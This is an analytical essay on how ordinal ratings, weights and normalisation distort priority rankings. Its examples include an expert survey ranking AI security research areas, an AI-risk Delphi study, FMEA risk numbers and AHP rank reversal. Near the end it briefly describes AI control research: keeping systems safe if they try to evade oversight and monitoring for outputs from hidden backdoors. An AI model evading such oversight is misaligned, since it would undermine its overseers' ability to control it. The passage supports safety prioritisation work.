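Numbering the answers from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5 cannot change a ranking by sum, because every option's score falls by the same amount. Multiplying the ratings on a single criterion can change the ranking. In the first comparison of formulas, the three invented options had ratings of 5.0 and 2.0 (A), 3.4 and 3.4 (B), and 2.5 and 4.2 (C), with tractability second. A sum with a weight of 0.5 on each criterion ranks them A, B, C. If the analyst doubles every tractability rating, the scores become 4.50, 5.10 and 5.45, and the order reverses. Halving the weight on tractability would restore the original order. For the same reason, an analyst who switches from dollars to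 thousands of dollars has to make the weight on cost a thousand times larger to keep the same ranking.

A product behaves the other way round. Doubling every tractability rating doubles every score and changes nothing. Adding a constant does change things, because

*I* × (*T* + *c*) = *IT* + *cI*,

and the extra *cI* is largest for the most important options. By product, the three options rank B, C, A. If the analyst numbers the tractability answers from 6 to 10 instead of 1 to 5, the scores become 35.0 for A, 28.6 for B and 23.0 for C. Option A goes from last to first although nobody has changed an answer.

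| Change to one criterion's ratings | Weighted sum | Product score |
|---|---|---|
| Add a constant | Same order | Order can change |
| Multiply by a positive constant | Order can change, unless the analyst divides the weight by the same constant | Same order |
| Renumber in any way that keeps the answers in order | Order can change | Order can change |

An ordinal scale guarantees only order, so the last row is the one that matters for it. For example, an option rated 5 and 2 beats an option rated 3 and 3 by sum (7 to 6) and by product (10 to 9). If the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 are replaced with 1, 2, 6, 7, 8, which keeps the answers in order, the second option wins by sum (12 to 10) and by product (36 to 16). With single ratings like these, renumbering can overturn any comparison except one in which one option is at least as good on both criteria and better on one.

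In *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, a column for quality engineers, Wheeler (2011) takes the strict view that rankings can't meaningfully be added or multiplied, because addition needs a scale with equal steps and multiplication also needs a true zero. The problem also arises when people compare options two at a time and an analyst turns their preferences into numbers. The ranking can change if the analyst assigns different numbers to the strength of those preferences, even though everyone still prefers the same options. Calvo calls this "intensity-of-preference" rank reversal.

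### Five ranks for one research area

"Access control and interface hardening", rated 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability, is a real example of how the rating scale can change a ranking. Its published rank is 44th. We calculated the other ranks below from the averages that O'Brien and colleagues published.

| How the analyst treats the same averages | Rank of access control |
|---|---|
| Product, answers numbered 1 to 5 | 44th |
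| Product, answers numbered 0 to 4 | 48th |
| Sum, which is correct if a step on either criterion means the same multiple | Tied 36th |
| Sum with weights, if a step means 10 times the importance but 3 times the tractability | 18th |
| Sum with weights, if a step means 3 times the importance but 10 times the tractability | 54th |

Starting the numbering at 0 takes 1 away from both ratings, so the new score is

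(*I* − 1) × (*T* − 1) = *IT* − (*I* + *T*) + 1.

Subtracting one point from each rating gives access control a score of 3.75 × 1.75, or 6.56. "Tamper-evidence and tamper-proofing", rated 3.57 on both criteria, drops from 12.76 to 6.61 and moves ahead. This happens because one point is a larger share of a low rating than of a high one. Access control loses 36% of its tractability rating and 21% of its importance rating, while tamper-proofing loses 28% of each. Three other areas overtake access control in the same way.

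Whether the scale should start at 0 or 1 depends on whether "strongly disagree" means no progress at all, because multiplying ratings requires a zero that means none of the thing being rated. The survey's wording doesn't favour either starting point, since a respondent who strongly disagrees that $10 million would bring "significant, measurable advancements" might expect no progress or a modest advance. If every respondent strongly disagrees for an area, it gets a fifth of the top rating on a scale starting at 1, but zero on a scale starting at 0.

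This choice has little effect on the IAPS list. The first eleven areas keep their places, and only access control moves more than two. The assumption that all steps on the rating scale are the same size matters far more.

If each step up stands for ten times as much, the ratings are logarithms, like the 80,000 Hours scores, and adding them is correct. Access control then ties with five other areas for 36th place. Bases other than ten also work, as long as both criteria use the same one. If a step of importance means a factor of ten and a step of tractability means a factor of three, the analyst has to give tractability 0.48 times the weight of importance, because the logarithm of 3 is 0.48 times the logarithm of 10. Access control then rises to 18th. If the two factors are swapped, it falls to 54th. Nobody asked the respondents how much a step was worth to them, so the survey data are consistent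 with all of these ranks.

Unequal steps also affect the averages themselves, before any formula combines them. Access control has an average importance of 4.75 from four people, which is possible only if three chose "strongly agree" and one chose "agree". "Oversight and monitoring of LLM-agents" averages 4.67 from nine people, and the published variance shows that seven chose "strongly agree", one "agree" and one "neutral". Access control therefore scores slightly higher on the 1 to 5 numbering. The order reverses on the spacing from the AI security ranking (−10, 0, 1, 10 and 100), where oversight of agents averages 79.0 and access control 77.5. An analyst who has only the published averages usually can't make this check, because it requires knowing how many people gave each answer.

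### Why agreement doesn't measure size

The word "significantly" in the IAPS importance statement sets a threshold for the reduction in risk. A respondent who takes it literally will report how confident they are that the reduction passes that threshold, not how large the reduction is. If respondents answer this way, assigning better numbers to their answers would not solve the problem.

Suppose a respondent regards a 5% cut in the risk as significant. One research area would certainly cut the risk by 6%. Another has a 50% chance of cutting it by 80% and would otherwise achieve nothing. The respondent should strongly agree with the statement for the first area and be neutral about the second, although the second would cut the risk by 40% on average, more than six times as much.

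The scale also stops at "strongly agree", although the survey's definition of severe harm has no upper limit. One area might halve the chance of an accident that kills 200 people, and another might halve the chance of an equally likely attack that kills 20,000. A respondent could have good reason to strongly agree that each would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm. The second would prevent a hundred times as many deaths on average, but respondents can express that difference only by rating the first area lower, which means reporting doubt they don't have.

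Ratios between scores are not evidence about how much more good one grant would do than another. In the published table, two areas have the maximum average importance score of 5.00, and the lowest average is 2.00. Read as amounts, these scores would make the most important areas only two and a half times as important as the least important. The top promise score of 21.25 is 4.6 times the bottom score of 4.67, but renumbering the answers from 0 to 4 changes that ratio to 9.75.

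O'Brien and colleagues say they chose concrete thresholds that experts from different backgrounds could use, and compare these thresholds to the numerical safety goals in nuclear regulation. The comparison is apt but doesn't help the ranking. A regulator can use a safety goal to decide whether a reactor is safe enough, but two reactors that both meet the goal may still differ greatly in safety.

The tractability statement also has a threshold, and it requires the advances to be measurable. This may favour research that produces tests and metrics over research whose results are harder to count. Respondents who commented on evaluation methodology did stress its many opportunities for "measurable progress".

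### Averaging across orders of magnitude

Averaging ratings can mislead even when the scale explicitly describes the size of each level. The clearest example is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study published in June 2026. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's answers and reasons between rounds. This one defined five levels of severity for each of ten areas of harm, three of which are shown here.

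| Level | Deaths and injuries | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None to minor violations |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation campaigns |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
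| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Breakdown of institutions, authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

These anchors are much more informative than levels of agreement, but the steps between them are very large and uneven. The logarithmic midpoint of each range is $100,000 for a minor loss (rated 2), $10 million for a substantial loss (3), $1 billion for a severe loss (4) and $1 trillion for a catastrophic loss (5). Moving from 2 to 3 or from 3 to 4 therefore multiplies the loss by a hundred, while moving from 4 to 5 multiplies it by a thousand.

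The last step is larger because the researchers revised it late, after learning in a pilot that some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. They raised the floor of the top level to $100 billion but left a gap below it, so a loss of $50 billion fits no level. They also acknowledge that the same level may not represent equal harm in different areas, since authoritarian lock-in might be as bad as 100 million deaths rather than one million.

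Each expert spread 100 percentage points across the five levels to show how likely each outcome was over five years. The mean severity multiplies each level's number by its probability and adds the results. To see what this hides, compare two invented risks:

- **Risk X** has an 80% chance of substantial harm and a 20% chance of catastrophe. Its mean severity is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 5 = 3.4.
- **Risk Y** has a 60% chance of substantial harm and a 40% chance of severe harm. Its mean severity is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 4 = 3.4.

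With the mid-range losses above, X has an expected loss of about $200 billion and Y about $406 million. The average gives them the same severity even though X is nearly 500 times as costly.

The same problem is milder among the study's five most severe risks. These figures assume that governments and companies add no new safeguards.

| Risk | Mean severity | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
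| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics have the same mean rating, yet the experts thought dangerous capabilities about 30% more likely to cause a catastrophe. If every catastrophe cost $1 trillion, the two risks would have expected losses of $215 billion and $166 billion from catastrophe alone. The lesser outcomes, valued at the middle of their ranges, would together add less than $1 billion to either. False information's mean rating is only 0.05 points below that of dangerous capabilities, but its expected loss on this assumption would be 40% lower.

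The difference in the probability of catastrophe between the two tied risks could be partly chance. The 95% confidence intervals run from 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities and from 12.0% to 21.6% for competitive dynamics, and experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophe was. The probability of catastrophe also isn't enough to determine which risk is worse, because the top level alone covers at least a hundredfold range of losses. If dangerous capabilities led to catastrophes costing $100 billion and competitive dynamics to catastrophes costing $10 trillion, the expected loss from catastrophe would be 77 times as large for competitive dynamics, even though it is less likely to lead to one.

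Averaging can also make remedies with different effects look alike. When experts assumed that companies and governments took pragmatic precautions, mean severity fell by 0.36 to 0.53 points for all 24 risks. A funder who measured benefit in points would see about the same gain for every risk. The funder would learn more from the probability of catastrophe, which fell from 16.6% to 7% for competitive dynamics, a cut of more than half, but only from 18% to 11% for power centralisation.

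The researchers collected full distributions because a single level would have hidden the experts' uncertainty. They also published the probability of catastrophe beside the mean, whereas most scored lists of interventions give only the mean.

### What happened to the risk priority number

Engineers have multiplied ordinal ratings for decades in failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which a team lists the ways a product or process could fail and decides which ones to fix first. According to *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022), FMEA began in a United States military standard in 1949, Ford brought it to the car industry in the 1970s, and it later spread to medical products and hospitals.

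An analysis can have hundreds of entries, so teams traditionally gave each one a risk priority number:

risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection.

Each rating runs from 1 to 10. A high detection rating means the team is unlikely to catch the fault in time. The result is between 1 and 1,000, and teams work on the highest numbers first. Some customers have required suppliers to act on every failure that scores above a set number.

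Wheeler points out that the thousand possible combinations of ratings produce only 120 different scores, unevenly spread, with as many as 24 combinations sharing a single score. On this scale, which runs to 1,000, a score of 360 is higher than the scores of 862 combinations. Fifteen combinations score exactly 360. One describes a hazardous failure that strikes without warning in about one vehicle in three, though engineers have a moderately good chance of catching it at the design stage. Another describes an equally common flaw in fit and finish that nobody can catch at that stage. Coarser ratings don't help, as one of Wheeler's clients found after switching to four levels, numbered 1, 3, 6 and 9, and still having 64 combinations share 16 scores.

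Shared scores are not a fault in themselves, since two different failures can be equally costly. The trouble is that these ones plainly aren't. Barsalou gives the example of two failures that both score 120:

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number | Action priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threatens life or limb, and checks almost always catch it | 10 | 6 | 2 | 120 | High |
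| Barely noticeable, and checks rarely or never catch it | 2 | 6 | 10 | 120 | Low |

Multiplying the three factors with equal weights, which critics often blame for misrankings, would be exactly right if the factors were real quantities instead of ratings. The cost of a failure times its probability times the chance of missing it is the expected cost. Suppose both failures affect one vehicle in a thousand. The first does $10 million of harm and checks miss it 1% of the time, while the second does $50 of harm and checks always miss it. Their expected costs are $100 and 5 cents per vehicle. They tie at 120 because the ratings compress a 200,000-fold difference in harm into 10 against 2.

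In June 2019, AIAG (2019), the American car industry's standards group, announced a joint handbook with its German counterpart, the VDA, so that suppliers would not have to follow different manuals for different customers. VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023), from the VDA's quality centre, lists replacing the risk priority number with "action priority" among the handbook's main changes. In slides presenting the *AIAG & VDA FMEA Handbook*, Gray (2019), an AIAG director, explained that the old number was replaced because it could not distinguish between the many combinations of ratings that produce the same score, such as 80.

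The team looks up the action priority in a table in the handbook, without doing any arithmetic. The table gives a verdict of high, medium or low for each of the thousand combinations of ratings. The team finds the band for severity, then occurrence, then detection. Ratings of 9, 3 and 7, in that order, lead to "high", and 8, 1 and 5 lead to "low". If the verdict is high, the team must improve the design or process, or record why existing controls are enough. A low verdict does not require action.

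Because the table uses only the order of the ratings, renumbering them without reordering them would not change its results. The table still depends on judgements about trade-offs, but the handbook sets these out openly for each group of combinations, so anyone can dispute them. The drawback is that the table gives a team with fifty "high" failures no ranking among them.

Barsalou simulated 10,000 combinations of ratings to see whether the new method would save work. Acting on all high and medium verdicts required no fewer improvements than acting on every score of 100 or more, but acting only on high verdicts required fewer. The main benefit is therefore that the new method changes which failures get attention. SAE International's *J1739* (2021), another engineering standard, introduced action priority, but Barsalou notes that it still lets teams use the old number instead.

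### Are ordinal scores good enough for a coarse sort?

Many people who use such scores accept the mathematical criticism but keep using them because, they say, they need only a rough division into promising and unpromising options, which small errors won't change. Several engineers argued this in comments on Wheeler's column. One called the risk priority number "an aid to engineering judgment and not a substitute for it". Another sorted failures into three classes by severity and used the number only within each class.

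The risk priority number carries some information, because a failure that is worse on all three ratings always gets a higher number. Wheeler's description of it as "nonsense squared" therefore goes too far.

The IAPS table also partly supports the defence. By our calculation, the top quarter of the list, 19 areas, is the same whether the answers are numbered from 0 or 1. If each step of importance means a factor of ten and each step of tractability a factor of three, 16 of the 19 stay in the top quarter. With the factors swapped, 18 stay. No area moves from the bottom quarter to the top quarter in any of these cases. A funder choosing 19 areas to examine more closely would therefore get mostly the same list under any of these assumptions, though access control would be on it under only one of them.

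This test is limited because every version starts from the same averages with the same ceiling. Coarse sorting also works as well as it does here because most areas in the table have similar ratings on both criteria, and it can fail badly when the two ratings differ.

Suppose an analyst rates severity on the Delphi study's five levels and likelihood in five equal bands, from 0–20% up to 80–100%, and multiplies the two. A catastrophe with a 10% chance scores 5 × 1 = 5, while a substantial harm with a 90% chance scores 3 × 5 = 15. At the mid-range losses, the expected cost is $100 billion for the catastrophe and $9 million for the substantial harm. If the analyst discarded every risk scoring below 10, they would drop the catastrophe and keep the substantial harm, even though the catastrophe's expected cost is about 11,000 times as high. The error comes from treating steps of severity as if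 they were as small as steps of likelihood, so a finer likelihood scale would not prevent it.

The risk analyst Tony Cox studied this problem in risk matrices, the coloured grids that sort hazards by likelihood and severity. Wolters Kluwer quotes his warning that the common belief in the matrices' value for "screening out less serious problems is not necessarily justified". Cox found that matrices can be very useful when the most likely hazards are also the most severe. But when the most likely hazards are the mildest, ranking hazards at random can be more accurate than using the matrix, according to an account of the result on the blog Eight to Late (2009).

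Wheeler's remedy keeps the three ratings but doesn't multiply them. Each failure gets a three-digit code, with severity first, then occurrence, then detection, and the team sorts the codes from highest to lowest. On a five-point scale, each of the 125 combinations gets its own code, and renumbering the ratings doesn't change the ranking as long as they stay in the same order. But a failure coded 511, which is extremely severe, very rare and easy to catch, always ranks above one coded 455, which is almost as severe, constant and impossible to catch. The code avoids meaningless arithmetic, but it never lets occurrence or detection outweigh a difference in severity. A funder who ranked interventions this way, with importance first, would put a problem that no grant could help solve above a slightly less important one that $10 million would solve.

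## How the weights and the list of options change the ranking

Even when everyone accepts the rating scale, a funder has to decide how much weight to give each criterion and which interventions to compare. In many scoring methods, these two decisions affect each other.

### A weight needs a range

Nobody can judge how important a criterion is without knowing how much the options differ on it, but people often set weights by asking about importance alone. Giving cost more weight than harm reduction would be absurd if every grant cost between $1.0 million and $1.1 million and some prevented ten times as much harm as others. It would be sensible if the grants cost between $1 million and $500 million and all prevented about the same amount of harm. Edalatpanah (2026), who proposes a new way to combine scores in *PEJWAK*, observes that weights have "no context-free interpretation". A weight sets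 the rate of exchange between criteria in one method and expresses a priority in another.

In a weighted sum, the weights determine how much gain on one criterion offsets a loss on another. Decision analysts therefore ask about "swings", the improvements from the worst option to the best on each criterion. In swing weighting, the funder imagines an intervention that matches the worst option on every criterion and picks the criterion they would most like to raise to the level of the best. That swing gets 100 points, and the funder gives the others points in proportion. Suppose harm reduction runs from 20 to 80 among the options and feasibility from 4 to 9, and the funder values the feasibility swing 60% as much as the harm reduction swing. The weights are then 100/160, or 0.625, for harm reduction and 60/160, or 0.375, for feasibility.

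A criterion's weight has to change in proportion to the gap between the best and worst options on it. If that gap halves, the analyst should halve the weight, then rescale all the weights to add up to 1.

Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, gives an example in which the wrong option wins because the weights ignore the range of each criterion, meaning the gap between the best and worst options. A buyer is choosing between three cars that cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. The buyer puts 70% of the weight on price and 10% each on fuel economy, performance and style, and rescales every criterion so that the best car gets 10 and the worst gets 0. The cheapest car, a Cavalier, wins with 7.0, although it saves at most $200 and is worst or joint worst on everything else. The Accord, which is best on the other three criteria, gets 3.0. When Monat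 corrects the weights for the ranges, the weight on price falls to 18% and the Accord wins by 8.2 to 1.8.

### How little people adjust their weights

Researchers have tested since the 1970s whether people adjust their weights to the range of the options without being prompted. In 1978, Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt had college students weight the criteria for choosing apartments and for choosing sites for liquefied natural gas plants. According to Monat, the range had a negligible effect on the weights.

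Later studies used an index that is 0 if people ignore a change of range and 1 if they fully adjust their weights for it. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, found too little adjustment with both methods they tested. Monat gives their average index as 0.34. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, found that results differed widely among three ways of asking for weights.

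| Method | What the person does | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Direct importance | States how important each criterion is | 0.12 |
| Swing weighting | Compares improvements from worst to best | 0.62 |
| Trade-off | Adjusts two options until they seem equally good | 0.63 to 0.78 |

Fischer's explanation was that people take more account of ranges when the task makes them compare criteria directly. Familiarity may matter too. Monat describes six experiments by Beattie and Baron, five of which found no sensitivity to range. The exception used invented scales of leadership and interpersonal skill, which respondents could not connect to anything they knew. People who already have an idea of the normal range of rents or salaries may base their weights on that range instead of the range among the options they are given.

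Swing weighting is a clear improvement on asking about importance, but it may not be enough. For someone who scores 0.62 on the index, as Fischer's swing weighters did, Monat calculates that the weight on price would be 0.507. The Cavalier would still outscore the Accord, 5.07 to 4.94.

The trade-off method has its own bias. In *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026) gave 336 participants a choice between apartments. The weights depended on whether the questions compared every criterion with the most important one or with the least important one. Asking both sets of questions reduced the bias. The paper also cites earlier experiments in which swing weighting gave important criteria too little weight and unimportant ones too much.

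Monat prefers to let people keep their importance weights and to set the ends of the scale at the best and worst values the decision-maker can imagine, instead of the best and worst among the options. Televisions costing $5,050 and $5,200 score 10 and 0 if they are the cheapest and most expensive on the list. On a scale from $6,000 (0) to $4,000 (10), they score 4.75 and 4.0, so a small difference in price produces a small difference in score.

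This usefully keeps the meaning of a weight stable, but the weight can still be wrong. Von Nitzsch and Weber found that weights based on people's intuitive idea of the range were no better than weights based on the ranges they were shown. Fischer also defended narrow scales because options can look the same on a wide one.

### How a hopeless option can change the winner

A rank reversal is a change in the order of two options caused by something that should not matter, such as adding a third option that nobody would choose. The usual cause is normalisation, the rescaling that lets an analyst combine criteria measured in different units. Min-max normalisation, which Monat's car buyer used, gives the worst option on the list 0 and the best 1:

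normalised score = (rating − lowest rating) ÷ (highest rating − lowest rating).

Suppose a funder rates three interventions on harm reduction and feasibility, normalises both criteria this way and gives them equal weights. The funder then adds a fourth intervention, D, which is worse than A on both criteria.

| Option | Harm reduction | Feasibility | Score without D | Score with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
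| A | 80 | 4 | 0.500 | 0.688 |
| B | 60 | 6 | 0.533 | 0.646 |
| C | 20 | 9 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| D | 75 | 1 | – | 0.458 |

Without D, option A has the best harm reduction and the worst feasibility, so its normalised scores are 1 and 0 and its average is 0.5. Option B scores (60 − 20)/60 = 0.667 for harm reduction and (6 − 4)/5 = 0.4 for feasibility, so its average is 0.533 and it ranks first.

Adding D lowers the bottom of the feasibility scale from 4 to 1. This raises A's feasibility score from 0 to 3/8 (0.375) and B's from 0.4 to 5/8 (0.625), while their harm reduction scores stay the same. Because A gains more than B, A now leads, even though neither option has changed and no one who could fund A would have reason to fund D.

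However, adding D changes how much a point of feasibility is worth in harm reduction. Without D, five points of feasibility count as much as 60 points of harm reduction, so one point of feasibility is worth 12 of harm reduction. B's two-point lead in feasibility is then worth 24, which outweighs A's 20-point lead in harm reduction. With D on the list, eight points of feasibility count as much as 60 of harm reduction, so B's lead is worth only 15 and no longer outweighs A's.

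The funder made the same mistake as the car buyer, leaving the weights unchanged when the range of feasibility grew by 60%. If the funder raises the weight on feasibility to 1.6 times the weight on harm reduction, B leads again, by 0.641 to 0.615. If the funder makes only a third of that adjustment, roughly what Von Nitzsch and Weber's subjects made, A stays ahead by 0.659 to 0.644.

Z-scores, another common normalisation, measure how many standard deviations each rating is from the average. They produce the same reversal here, because the average and the standard deviation also depend on which options are on the list. B scores higher than A without D on the list (0.05 against −0.03), but A scores higher than B when D is included (0.28 against 0.20).

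An exaggerated proposal can distort the ranking more than a hopeless one. If someone submits a plan that claims 1,000 points of harm reduction, min-max normalisation shrinks the gap between A and C on that criterion from the whole scale to 6% of it. Feasibility then determines the ranking almost entirely, and C scores higher than both A and B. The funder may recognise the exaggeration and reject the plan but still choose the wrong one of the others.

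The first result also holds only for a narrow range of weights. Among the original three options, B wins only if the weight on harm reduction is between 47% and 55%. A wins above that range and C wins below it. Hamel and Kostner (2024) point out in *Multi-Weight Ranking for Multi-Criteria Decision Making* that even a slight change in the weights of a weighted sum can alter the ranking.

### Fixed bounds and products

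Fixed bounds prevent these reversals because each option's score depends only on its own ratings. If harm reduction always runs from 0 to 100 and feasibility from 0 to 10, A and B both score 0.60 and stay tied no matter which options the funder adds.

Choosing the bounds is still a judgement about weights. If the feasibility scale starts at 1 instead of 0, B leads by 0.578 to 0.567. The funder should therefore check that, for example, going from 0 to 100 on harm reduction is worth as much as going from 0 to 10 on feasibility. They need to check only once, because adding options later can't change the answer.

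Multiplying ratio-scaled ratings doesn't require bounds. If harm reduction and feasibility are quantities with true zeros, their products are 320 for A, 360 for B, 180 for C and 75 for D. B ranks first whether or not D is included. Dividing each feasibility rating by the highest one, or by the total, would not change the order.

Min-max normalisation removes this protection because it subtracts the lowest rating before dividing, and subtracting a constant can change the order of products. Suppose the funder starts with A, B and D. A's normalised scores multiply to 1 × 0.6 = 0.6. B scores 0 because it has the lowest harm reduction, and D scores 0 because it has the lowest feasibility. If the funder adds C, A's score falls to 0.375 and B's rises to 0.417, so B overtakes A, while C itself scores 0.

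### Belton and Gear's objection to the analytic hierarchy process

The argument about rank reversal began with the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), a popular method devised by Thomas Saaty. On each criterion, users compare options two at a time, saying how many times better one is than the other, and the method converts these comparisons into shares that add up to 1. Mazurek and Calvo (2025), in *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP*, trace the systematic study of the problem to a 1983 paper by Belton and Gear, which showed that adding a dominated or nearly identical option could change the order of the original options.

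The same thing happens to A, B and C if the funder converts their ratings into shares. With equal weights, A leads B by 0.355 to 0.345. Suppose a second team then submits an exact copy of A. The copy adds 50% to the total for harm reduction but only 21% to the total for feasibility, so each option's share of harm reduction shrinks more than its share of feasibility. B now leads each copy of A by 0.255 to 0.254, even though a second team's willingness to do the same work is no reason to prefer B.

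Saaty and Vargas replied that reversals are not always undesirable, because a new option can legitimately change the context of a decision. This is sometimes true. If two teams offer to test AI models for dangerous cyber abilities and a third offers the same tests for a tenth of the price, the funder learns that the first two may be overpriced. But a funder who learns something from a new option should change the relevant ratings. In the example with the copy, the ranking reverses even though the funder learns nothing about A or B, and the direction of the reversal depends only on which total grew faster.

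Saaty and Vargas also proposed an "ideal mode", which divides each rating by the best one on the list instead of by the total. A copy or a dominated option can't set a new best, so adding one no longer changes the order, but other additions still can. In ideal mode, A leads B by 0.722 to 0.708. If the funder adds an option rated 100 for harm reduction and 1 for feasibility, B leads A by 0.633 to 0.622, and the new option comes last.

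James Dyer, a critic of the AHP, saw many of these reversals as violations of the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that a preference between two options should not depend on a third. Forty years later, people still disagree about how much this matters. Cabral, Giarda and colleagues (2025), in *Closing a 17-Year Gap*, identify three positions:

- **Positivists**, such as Wang and Triantaphyllou, hold that a reliable method should not produce reversals, and they devised tests to catch them.
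- **Constructivists**, such as Figueira and Roy, answer that no true ranking exists for a method to discover. On their view, instability reflects how imprecise ordinal data are.
- **Pragmatists**, such as Yang, set the philosophy aside and look for versions of a method that are provably stable.

Hamel and Kostner argue that a reversal can be useful if the analyst can trace its cause. Their method ranks an option by how many others it matches or beats under every acceptable set of weights, so adding weak options that resemble A can lift A above B. They suggest deleting everything the winner dominates and ranking again, which can reveal an unusual option. This makes sense for a recommendation system meant to offer variety.

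The constructivist position suits decisions about taste better than decisions about AI safety grants. A funder who wants to prevent as much harm as possible per dollar cares about each grant's effect, and however uncertain that effect is, adding a bad proposal to the spreadsheet doesn't change it. A grant's value can depend on which other grants are funded, as when two filters catch the same attacks, but it shouldn't depend on which other proposals are listed. Figueira and Roy are right, though, that a reversal often shows that two options were close. In a weighted sum, changing the rest of the list also can't reverse two options if one is better on every criterion.

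### Five types of reversal

Cabral and colleagues list five types of rank reversal from an earlier review of the field.

| Type | What happens |
|---|---|
| I | The order changes when someone adds or removes an irrelevant option |
| II | The winner changes when a worse option replaces one of the losers |
| III | Adding or removing an irrelevant option creates a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A |
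| IV | Rankings of smaller groups of options conflict with the full ranking |
| V | The order changes when someone removes a criterion on which all the options are equal |

The example with D is type I. The same four options can also produce type II. A leads when all four are on the list, but if C's feasibility drops from 9 to 6 and nothing else changes, B takes first place from A by 0.833 to 0.800.

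Type V can arise when a funder drops cost as a criterion because every proposal costs the same. In a plain weighted sum, the ranking stays the same if the funder scales up the remaining weights by the same factor. It can change if the funder redistributes the weight on cost unevenly, for example by giving it all to feasibility.

### An audit of published examples

Cabral and colleagues wrote software for three tests that Wang and Triantaphyllou proposed in 2008 and applied it to 27 worked examples covering 20 published methods. They followed each paper's steps and reconstructed any missing ones from the published results.

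| Test | What must hold | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stable winner | The top option stays on top when a losing option gets slightly worse | 26 (96.3%) | 1 (3.7%) |
| 2. Transitivity | Ranking the options two at a time produces no cycles | 23 (85.2%) | 4 (14.8%) |
| 3. Recomposition | The ranking rebuilt from those pairs matches the original exactly | 14 (51.9%) | 13 (48.1%) |

For the first test, the software takes each losing option in turn and worsens it on every criterion by a random amount, normally no larger than the gap to the option ranked just below. It then ranks all the options again and checks whether the winner has changed. The second test splits the problem into every possible pair of options, ranks each pair on its own and looks for cycles. The third combines the pairs into a full ranking. Any example that fails the second test also fails the third, but nine of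 the 13 examples that failed the third had no cycles.

Cabral and colleagues blame most of those nine failures on normalisation, since many methods compute their reference points from all the options on the list. Min-max scoring is an extreme case. If the funder compares only A and B, each gets 1 on the criterion where it is better and 0 on the other. With equal weights they tie at 0.5, as would any two options that each win on one of two criteria, even if one wins by a lot and the other by a little.

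A ranking can pass the first test and still contain a cycle. Cabral and colleagues also ranked nine cryptocurrencies with TOPSIS, a method that scores options by their distance from an ideal one. Bitcoin stayed first no matter how the software worsened the others. But in the paired comparisons, BNB beat Litecoin, Litecoin beat Ethereum, and Ethereum beat BNB. The order below Bitcoin was therefore partly arbitrary, which matters to someone choosing the top three currencies but not to someone choosing only one.

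The 96.3% doesn't show that rankings withstand additions as extreme as D, because the first test only makes small changes to options already on the list and never adds a new one. The third test is very strict, because a single swap near the bottom counts as a failure. Researchers picked the 27 examples to demonstrate their own methods, so a failure rate of nearly half is more striking than it would be in a random sample of rankings in use.

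### Adding an area to the IAPS list

The promise score would pass all three tests. O'Brien and colleagues used a fixed scale from 1 to 5 and multiplied each area's own averages together, so adding a research area can push others down the list but can't reverse the order of any two existing areas.

That protection would have disappeared if they had normalised the averages first. Importance runs from 2.00 to 5.00 in their table and tractability from 2.33 to 4.33, a range two-thirds as wide. By our calculation, min-max normalising the averages and weighting them equally would produce the same ranking as summing the original averages with 40% of the weight on importance and 60% on tractability. "Access control and interface hardening" would fall from a tie for 36th in an equal-weight sum of the original averages to 47th.

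If the list included one more area of ordinary importance, and every respondent strongly disagreed that $10 million would bring progress in it, that area would score 1 on tractability. This would widen the range of tractability scores from 2.00 to 3.33, so each point of tractability would count for less. Access control would rise from 47th to 35th as a result.

With a fixed scale, adding an area to the list does not change how the other areas' scores are calculated from their ratings, but it may change the ratings. Respondents saw a list of all the areas in a category before rating them one by one. If some of them rated each area relative to the others, an extra area could have changed their ratings in a way that no formula could correct.

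### Dividing one topic into several areas

A fixed scale also does not correct for how finely the list divides each topic. This affects one of the survey's main findings, that six of the ten highest-scoring areas centre on better evaluations of dangerous capabilities.

Evaluation had many chances to appear because two of the 20 categories are devoted to it, with nine areas between them, and other categories contain more evaluation work. For instance, "Cyber evaluations" and "Quantifying cyber threats from advanced capabilities" are in different categories but overlap heavily. The first covers tests of how well a model can exploit or defend against security weaknesses, and the second covers "threat modeling and evaluation" of cyber threats from advanced models. O'Brien and colleagues cite the same publication by the UK's AI Security Institute as example work for both.

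We calculated the following counts without changing any published rating. If the two cyber areas were a single entry, five of the top ten would be about evaluation instead of six. If that entry also included the evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers and for deception, the number would fall to three. The merged area would still be in the top ten, since all four of its parts score above 18, and three areas on other topics would move up into the top ten.

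AI control, which aims to keep AI systems safe even if they try to evade oversight, appears instead as a single area, "Control mechanisms for untrusted models", in 15th place with a promise score of 17.00. Its description covers monitoring for outputs from hidden backdoors, methods borrowed from managing insider threats, safety cases for control tools, and monitoring of a model's internal workings. If these four topics were separate areas with the same ratings as the whole, control would hold four of the top 19 places.

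A funder who gave equal grants to the top ten areas would spend 60% of the money on evaluation if it used the published list and 30% if it merged the four areas, even though the experts' opinions would be the same.

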